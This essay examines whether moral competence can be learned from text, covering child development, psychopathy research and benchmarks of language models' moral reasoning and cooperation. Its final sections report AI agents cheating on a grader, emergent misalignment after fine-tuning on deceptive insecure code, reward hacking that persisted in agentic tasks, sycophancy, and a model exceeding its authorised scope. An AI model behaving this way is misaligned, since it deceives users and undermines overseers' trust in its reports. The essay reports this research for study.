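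Words about care and harm made up more than 95 per cent of children's moral language at age one. Talk of fairness and cheating rose to more than 10 per cent by age six, and talk of authority reached 5 per cent by age five. Talk of loyalty never exceeded 2 per cent. Children talked more about cheating than their caretakers did, and less about fairness. They also said that things were "not fair" more often than that things were fair, which fits the suspicion that people mostly talk about morality when something has gone wrong.

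The figure for one-year-olds may overstate how much they talk about caring for others, because "help" is one of the most frequent words in the care category, and a one-year-old who says "help me" may be thinking only of herself. The later changes are more interesting, because morally relevant talk about what is "mine" and "yours" was most common at three, the age at which children start to object when a puppet takes somebody else's things. However, none of the five categories picks out promises or agreements, so the study does not show how much children hear about the commitments that matter most to Tomasello.

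Ramezani and colleagues then asked whether this speech contains enough information to classify moral statements by adults. They trained 48 simple statistical models, each on the morally relevant speech of either children or caretakers up to a given age, and tested them on tweets, Reddit comments and everyday rules of thumb. The models classified statements by whether they were morally relevant and by which foundation they expressed. Guessing would be right half the time on the first task and one time in ten on the second, or one in five for the Reddit comments. The models did better than guessing, and about as well as similar models trained on the adult material. Those adult-trained models correctly identified moral relevance in 65 per cent of tweets and 61 per cent of rules of thumb.

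So a fairly small amount of family talk contains usable information about what adults treat as moral. But adults had compiled the word list and judged the training examples, and half of the models started from word meanings that other researchers had extracted from much larger bodies of text. Those that relied on family talk alone did worse. The tasks were also easier than judging Ana. Classifying "she stole from her friend" as cheating requires recognising the subject, but not working out whether the theft was excusable.

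### Judging well and caring less

If a person can make normal moral judgements without being moved by them, then a machine's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence that anything moves it. Psychopathic offenders are the best-known possible examples of such people. Psychopathy, which clinicians score with a standard checklist, is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, little remorse, and impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

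In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders from the same Dutch psychiatric centre and 35 healthy men. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to accept impersonal harm than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly.

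The men also answered more ordinary questions, including how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. Psychopathic offenders scored 276 on average, healthy men 286 and the other offenders 290. These differences were not significant either, but with such small groups they could hide a real one. The standard error of the 10-point gap between psychopathic offenders and healthy men is about

√(33²/14 + 45²/35) ≈ 12

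so the psychopathic offenders' true average could plausibly be anywhere from 34 points below the healthy men's to 14 points above it. The lower end would be a substantial deficit, about three quarters of the standard deviation among healthy men. The dilemmas leave similar room for doubt. In eight of the 11 where the harm would benefit other people, psychopathic offenders were more willing to cause it than the comparison groups, in four cases by 20 to 40 per cent.

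Neither half of the paper's title follows directly from the men's answers to the dilemmas. Each dilemma ended with the question "Would you X?", which is about what a man would do and only indirectly about what he thinks is right. Cima and colleagues also did not measure whether the men cared about their answers. They inferred indifference from the men's crimes and checklist scores, and from a stress test in which the psychopathic offenders, unlike the others, showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol.

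Earlier studies had suggested that psychopaths do not really understand morality. Adult psychopaths typically judged wearing pyjamas to a restaurant to be as forbidden as hitting a waiter there. But an offender who wants to impress a psychologist has good reason to condemn everything. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore told 109 prisoners how many of the acts were morally wrong and how many only broke a convention, so the prisoners could not condemn them all equally. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

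The philosopher Neil Levy objects that this version of the test makes the task easier. A prisoner who knows that exactly five of the ten acts are moral wrongs can identify them by elimination if he recognises the five breaches of convention. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, also points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, which doesn't surprise him, since intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use language. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did somewhat worse. Levy's explanation is that they had to fall back on their own judgement when cleverer strategies failed.

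Levy's explanation fits a text-trained model uncomfortably well, because such a model learns almost entirely from patterns in how others use language. If caring about victims normally helps people judge unfamiliar harms, the explanation also suggests that learners who rely on verbal patterns, whether people or models, should do well on standard cases and worse on cases that people seldom discuss.

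There is some evidence of this in humans. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. In its study, community volunteers answered separate questions about causing emotional distress and causing physical harm, and psychopathy did affect their answers. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. Its results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of what society approves of.

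The wider literature is divided on whether psychopaths' moral judgement is impaired. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that studies of explicit moral judgement have found no consistent deficit in psychopaths. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists some studies in which psychopathy made people more willing to sacrifice one person for many, and others in which it made no difference. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, psychopathy is associated with choosing such sacrifices but not with judging them acceptable, and psychopathic people find moral conflicts less unpleasant. Juvenile offenders show a broader range of abnormal moral reasoning than adults do. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggests that the adults' reasoning may have matured, or that they may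 just have become better at giving acceptable answers.

On balance, people with shallow emotions can make many ordinary moral judgements correctly, though probably not all of them. So a person can know much of what is right without being moved by it. This doesn't show that a language model is a psychopath, because psychopaths' indifference is a fact about their emotions, and claims about a model need separate evidence. It also supports the argument against learning morality from text less than it might seem to, because psychopathic offenders grew up among people and depended on them for food and care. If they still do not care about others, then needing others is not enough to make a human moral, and the first premise leaves out something important.

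### Feedback without mutual need

Developers continue to train a language model after pretraining. Suppose that in this post-training a model has to write Ana's message to Ben. One draft invents a flat tyre, and another admits to the lunch and offers to drive him next week. Raters prefer the honest draft, and the developers adjust the model so that such answers become more likely. The model thus gets a response to something it has produced, which reading can't provide. Developers also abandon versions that behave badly, much as early humans in Tomasello's account stopped hunting with bad partners.

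The resemblance has limits, because the raters and the model do not need each other as partners do. Under Roberts's rule, natural selection favours helping only when the helper has a large enough stake in the recipient. A model that gains nothing from Ben's continued health has no stake in him, so under this rule no benefit to Ben could outweigh even a small loss to the model. But developers can reward helping directly, so they can train a model to help Ben without giving it any stake in him. They cannot assume that the result resembles human concern, which on Tomasello's account grew out of such stakes.

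As with partner choice in humans, they also risk favouring those who help only when watched. The raters in the example saw two drafts and preferred the honest one. Their preference may have encouraged consideration for Ben or a habit of sounding sorry, since either would earn the same rating.

A text-trained system is furthest from being a partner who answers for commitments. If a model tells Ben it will remind him about his next appointment and then doesn't, it can produce a perfect apology. Whether that apology means anything depends partly on whether the model will remember the failure and do better next time, which developers could arrange. It is harder to say what the model would lose if Ben stopped trusting it. The company that sells it would lose a customer, so in practice Ben complains to the company. In this respect the model resembles a clerk who makes promises on his employer's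 behalf, except that a clerk can also be ashamed of breaking them.

Some researchers think that communication can supply part of what is missing. The philosopher Travis LaCroix has argued that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, meaning a dependable match between what an AI system pursues and what people value. A system that could only watch Ben's behaviour might never find out that his sister had offered to drive him, whereas a system that can talk can ask. This makes language more valuable than the argument against text allows, but it doesn't make language sufficient, since Ana and Ben communicated perfectly well and she still went to lunch.

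Kovač, Portelas and colleagues take a more developmental approach in *The SocialAI School*. They observe that most AI research on social agents studies how a culture emerges among many agents. Drawing on Tomasello and the psychologist Jerome Bruner, they argue that researchers should also study the abilities that let a newcomer enter an existing culture. Both children and AI systems that have to work with people are newcomers of this kind.

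Developers could go further and give an agent a drive towards mutual understanding, for example by rewarding it when it and its partner reach the same view of their task. This would address the argument's point about shared intentionality, because the agent would learn by coordinating with someone, not just by reading. It would do little to motivate the agent to act morally, since two bank robbers can understand each other completely and a con artist has to understand his victim very well.

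To reproduce the rest of Tomasello's conditions, developers would have to make the agent's own success depend on partners it could not easily replace. It is doubtful that anyone should want this, because an agent that needs its partners has a reason to look after them but also a reason to hide its failures, so that they don't choose someone else. Early humans presumably had the same temptation, but they could at least watch each other at the carcass, and everyone in the party depended on the others.

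## What language models trained on text can and cannot do

A language model may write Ben a good apology because its answer depends on what he lost, or because apologies in its training text usually look like that. In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish the first case, moral competence, from the second, mere moral performance. They argue that competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when people rely on it widely, for example to help allocate organs for transplant.

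Models already perform well in many settings. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, quotes the philosopher Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, on studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for various choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. Overall, they did not agree more with the human justifications than with the model's. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not it had.

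### Three obstacles to testing competence

The first obstacle Haas and colleagues describe is the facsimile problem, in which a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training text. That text includes most of the test questions people have devised, along with commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases in which the familiar answer is wrong.

Moore and Gottlieb's course slides, *Moral evaluations*, give a pair of cases that could serve this purpose. A man does not know that he is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on sleeping with his son's wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic and everyone involved consents. A model that reacts to the resemblance to incest would condemn both, although the second involves no deceit.

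The second obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their relevance depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose changing such details one at a time, including the wording and format of the question. Suppose testers change a decisive fact in one set of cases and an irrelevant fact in another. A competent judge would change its verdicts in the first set and keep them in the second. Testers need both sets because a model that condemns everything would pass the second but fail every case in the first.

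The third obstacle is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life such as medicine and business. Better question design cannot remove this difficulty, and Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort.

This notion of competence is fairly modest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that some people reserve the term for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack competence in that strong sense. The tests that Haas and colleagues propose would not settle whether a model has this stronger competence, but they could show that its verdicts depend on the right facts, which is the second of the four things a moral learner might acquire.

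### Finding what matters in a story

Most tests of language models' moral abilities make the morally relevant facts easy to spot. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated these abilities. Of these, 66 used fixed test cases, and almost all 69 made the relevant facts stand out. For example, a test case might read "She stole from her friend" rather than "She put the envelope from her friend's desk in her bag", which leaves the reader to notice what is wrong. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information.

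The survey also found that 52 papers compared the models' verdicts with some reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Only three papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information. Thirty-three had models justify their verdicts, but no paper checked whether the justifications had produced those verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues tested no models, so their survey shows gaps in the evidence but not how models would do on better tests.

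Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to fill one of these gaps. They gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 short moral stories. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and identify what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each point.

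In the first experiment, which used 12 published stories and 590 raters, no model did significantly worse than people on any point. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were significantly better than people at identifying what mattered. The second experiment, with 586 raters, used 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered in these stories, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from people. None of the six models differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

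Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the differences were moderate. Their statistical method gives each system a score β, with the human answers at zero. The probability that a rater prefers the system's answer to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second, which means raters would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time, down from about 53 per cent. In the second experiment, the figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were about 45 and 47 per cent.

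The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers kept the best of about five for each story but used each model's first answer. If human and model answers had the same distribution of quality and raters judged quality perfectly, the best of five human answers would beat a model's answer five times in six. Real raters are less reliable, so the advantage was smaller, but these models probably compared better with a typical person than the results suggest.

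It is also unclear how well the raters recognised moral skill. In the second experiment, they did not judge professional philosophers' answers significantly better than those of the general public. Perhaps philosophers are no better at such tasks, or perhaps raters respond to style, as people did in *A moral Turing test*, where length and typing errors influenced their judgements. The two sets of stories also differed in content as well as in how clearly they presented the relevant facts, so a stronger test would tell the same story in both ways.

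### Listing considerations and using them

Seth Lazar, one of the sceptics, has since argued that the evidence supports a more favourable view. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. Models had done rather badly when researchers scored their open answers against these lists. Zhu and Lazar objected that the philosophers had been asked for a list and the models for an essay, so they asked the models for lists too.

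On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists captured far more of the philosophers' points than the open answers did:

| Model | Points captured in a list (%) | Score for an open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of the relevant considerations. This is good evidence that text supplies much of this knowledge. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the measure hardly separates strong models from weak ones. A list can also score well by being long, since one that included every consideration that has ever mattered in a dilemma would capture all the philosophers' points without showing any judgement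 about which applied.

Zhu and Lazar partly answer this worry by arguing that the models' additional points were mostly relevant. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. However, GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own lists had the best ratio, with 4.4 extra points for each one missing. Human judges who did not know who had written each list would be a better check.

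They also found faults in the philosophers' lists. For instance, 44 per cent did not meet the benchmark's requirement that points be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. So part of the models' poor performance was due to the test. But a reader given a dilemma already knows there is a moral problem to solve, so better results on MoReBench do not answer Kilov and colleagues' concern about whether models can notice one.

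### Answers that depend on labels

If a model's verdict changes when only the labels on the options change, the verdict cannot be a response to the moral facts. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The earlier study labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg gave Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the same 50,000 pairs of outcomes but labelled the outcomes in each pair "(A)" and "(B)".

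The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The moral preferences Oh and Demberg calculated from these choices were almost entirely reversed. Swapping the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" also changed the results considerably. The model did much better when the moral considerations did not conflict.

A model's habit of picking the same answer can look like a value. Suppose the second outcome, (B), spares the younger people in 60 per cent of the pairs. A model that always answers (B) will seem to favour the young by 60 to 40, even though it ignores the outcomes. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the original study's data. When they balanced the data, some of the models' apparent preferences disappeared.

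Llama 2 7B is too old and small to represent current models, but larger and newer ones have related problems. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, Yuan and colleagues tested 20 models in 2024 on dilemmas where either choice is defensible. Even the best models gave the same answer only 60 to 80 per cent of the time when a dilemma was reworded. Zhu and Lazar cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

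People are inconsistent too, so a fair test needs a human comparison. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues measured how well general values predicted judgements about particular cases, in both people and models. MINT Lab reports that values explained between 17 and 38 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, but only 1 to 10 per cent in GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's. Both models gave reasonably consistent answers within each questionnaire, so they could describe a coherent set of values that did little to predict their judgements about particular cases.

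### What text supplies and what later training adds

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model that allowed an early comparison of pretraining with further training. They trained it on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, such as whether it is all right to ignore a phone call from a friend. Human reviewers accepted up to 92.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a 2020 model that had only been pretrained. The researchers took this as a sign that size alone does not give a pretrained model human values.

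That result may reflect GPT-3's ability to answer questions more than its moral knowledge. Pretraining had taught it to continue a text, and after a moral question, another question may be a more likely continuation than an answer. Delphi also learned a particular outlook from its examples. Oh and Demberg cite an analysis that found Delphi's principles close to liberal Western views.

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) showed that pretrained models had learned more than one moral outlook. When a prompt gave GPT-3 and similar models a liberal or conservative identity, their moral arguments appealed to the values that psychologists associate with that group. One would expect this, since the people who wrote the training text disagree about morality. Pretraining enables a model to argue for many moral positions but does not commit it to any of them.

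Developers no longer need a special collection of moral judgements to get sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Zhu and Lazar write that pretraining, followed by training on instructions and human ratings, was enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning. Post-training also makes models' choices more consistent. In Yuan and colleagues' 2024 tests, models chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, and their preferences hardly changed when the dilemma included bad consequences.

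Language models differ greatly in how they assign blame. In a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, summarised by MINT Lab, seven models judged more than 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared that person in 86.9 per cent. Both models presumably learned from much of the same kind of web text, so post-training probably explains much of the difference. But their pretraining data also differed, and separating the two causes would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

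Post-training can also have unintended effects. Oh and Demberg note that rewarding answers that match users' beliefs has led models to tell people what they want to hear. *Google’s Paradigms of Intelligence team says safety features make Gemini less ‘spiritual’* (Greene, 2026) describes another possible side effect. Google researchers tested three small models, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2, that developers had trained not to claim consciousness. They concluded that this training also made the models' answers about which other things have minds less like people's. This could affect moral judgement, because whether something can suffer depends partly on whether it has a mind.

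### Repeated games and shared resources

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had models play simple games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4, a 2023 model, never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. This is the "trigger" strategy from Skyrms's repeated game. It protects a player from exploitation but ends a partnership over a single mistake. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

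GPT-4 did worse in a game where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. The fair solution is to take turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even though it could predict the partner's pattern when asked. It began to alternate too when the researchers had it make that prediction before each move.

Shared resources create a similar problem for larger groups. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) had groups of five agents fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. The agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow back to 50. Among the models tested, which included GPT-4o, even the best kept the resource going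 in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups did better when the agents could talk, and when the researchers had them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Stronger reasoning does not necessarily make a model more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each model 100 points to keep or put into a shared pool, which was doubled and divided equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of cases, and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, in 20 per cent.

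One explanation is that training on problems with a correct answer taught o1 to look for the choice that earns the most points. That would be an effect of post-training, although o1 and GPT-4o may differ in other ways. Such a choice is hardly immoral in a game where the points don't affect anyone's welfare, but it is a reason not to assume that models will cooperate better as they get better at solving problems.

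### Misunderstandings and promises

Joint tasks test a different skill, because the partners want the same result and have to understand each other to get it. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (November 2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four kinds of puzzle in which each partner lacked something the other had. In one kind, only one agent could see the map, and only its partner could move. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results do not show how well the newest models cooperate.

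The pairs solved 60.5 per cent of 400 puzzles within the 30-turn limit. Their success rate was 80 per cent at spotting differences between two scenes, 73 per cent at completing a grid together, 55 per cent at the map task, and 34 per cent at describing abstract shapes. Hernandez and Wilson list human success rates of roughly 70 to 96 per cent from related experiments, but those used different formats, so they allow only a rough comparison.

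The agents talked a lot but often failed to use the feedback they received. One pair learned that two symbols in its answer were wrong, tried another answer, then resubmitted the first. Another pair blamed the checking tool when it found a remaining error in a grid, and declared the grid finished. Failures to use feedback appeared in 78.5 per cent of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5 per cent of the successful ones.

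Part of that difference may be due to length. Unsuccessful conversations gave the agents more chances to make mistakes because they could run for the full 30 turns, while successful ones took 11 on average. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because failures to check progress were more common in successful conversations. GPT-4o both took part in the study and identified the errors in all the conversations.

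Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions telling both agents, among other things, to question their assumptions, never resubmit a rejected answer and change strategy after two failures. In 200 new puzzles, success rose to 70.5 per cent. The standard error of the 10-point improvement is about

√(0.605 × 0.395/400 + 0.705 × 0.295/200) ≈ 0.04

so the true gain probably lies between 2 and 18 points. The instructions did not change the model itself. GPT-4o could therefore repair some misunderstandings that it would otherwise have left alone, much as GPT-4 could take turns once it had predicted its partner's move.

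*PARLEY* does not test commitment or fairness, because neither agent could gain by deserting the other or taking a larger share. A test of commitment would need a temptation, like the bribes that Kachel and Tomasello offered children. For example, researchers could have an agent promise to help a partner, then offer it a more rewarding task with no penalty for leaving. They could record whether it stayed, asked to be released, or left without telling its partner. They would also have to compare agents that had made a promise with agents that had not, since a model may stay only because it was instructed to finish what it starts.

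Models can also make promises they have no means of keeping, the subject of *Empty Commitments* (2026). A model that can't send messages later will fail to keep a promise to remind Ben on Thursday, however well it understands why he needs the reminder. Developers can fix this by giving the model a calendar and a memory, but it is harder to make it understand who is entitled to what. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) raises this problem for group chats. Suppose a model promises Ben a reminder and Ana replies that it needn't bother. If a joint commitment gives Ben a claim of his own, Ana cannot release the model from its promise unless she is speaking for him.

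### Good judgement and bad conduct

Moral knowledge learned from text can improve behaviour if someone uses it to guide actions. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used a language model's moral knowledge to steer other AI agents in text-based adventure games. MINT Lab reports that this reduced immoral actions by 39 per cent without making the agents worse at the games. But a model does not necessarily apply such knowledge to its own behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues write that a model's ability to understand moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave in line with them.

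A recent experiment at Google DeepMind shows that AI agents' conduct can vary even under a clear rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading, and within 27 minutes the trick had spread to others. 14 per cent of the agents cheated, while about a quarter reported the cheating.

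The agents' reports of cheating resemble norm enforcement by onlookers, which young children show and captive chimpanzees apparently do not. However, an agent may risk nothing by reporting a cheat, and post-training may have rewarded it for raising such problems. The cheating is easier to interpret because the agents had been told the rule, so a lack of information does not explain why some broke it.

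Post-training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained no moral opinions. Yet when the researchers asked the retrained model general questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or malicious, such as praise for enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

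The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, so the model must have responded to the difference between helping someone and deceiving them. During pretraining, it may have learned from text that people who secretly harm others tend to be bad in other ways too. A small amount of later training would then have determined which kind of character it imitated.

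Later studies support this explanation. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, even in very small models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns of activity inside the affected models that corresponded to particular kinds of character. The pattern that best predicted the bad behaviour was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable people.

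A model can also behave well in conversation but badly in other work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then began to misbehave more widely. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversational tests but still misbehaved when it had to carry out tasks on its own. A developer who only asked this model moral questions would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

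The problem also occurs outside experiments designed to produce it. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore an affected model's behaviour, which is encouraging for developers who discover the damage in time. But this suggests that these models' good conduct depends heavily on their most recent training. The bad examples had presumably left the models' knowledge of right and wrong largely intact, yet that knowledge seems to have done little to prevent the bad behaviour.
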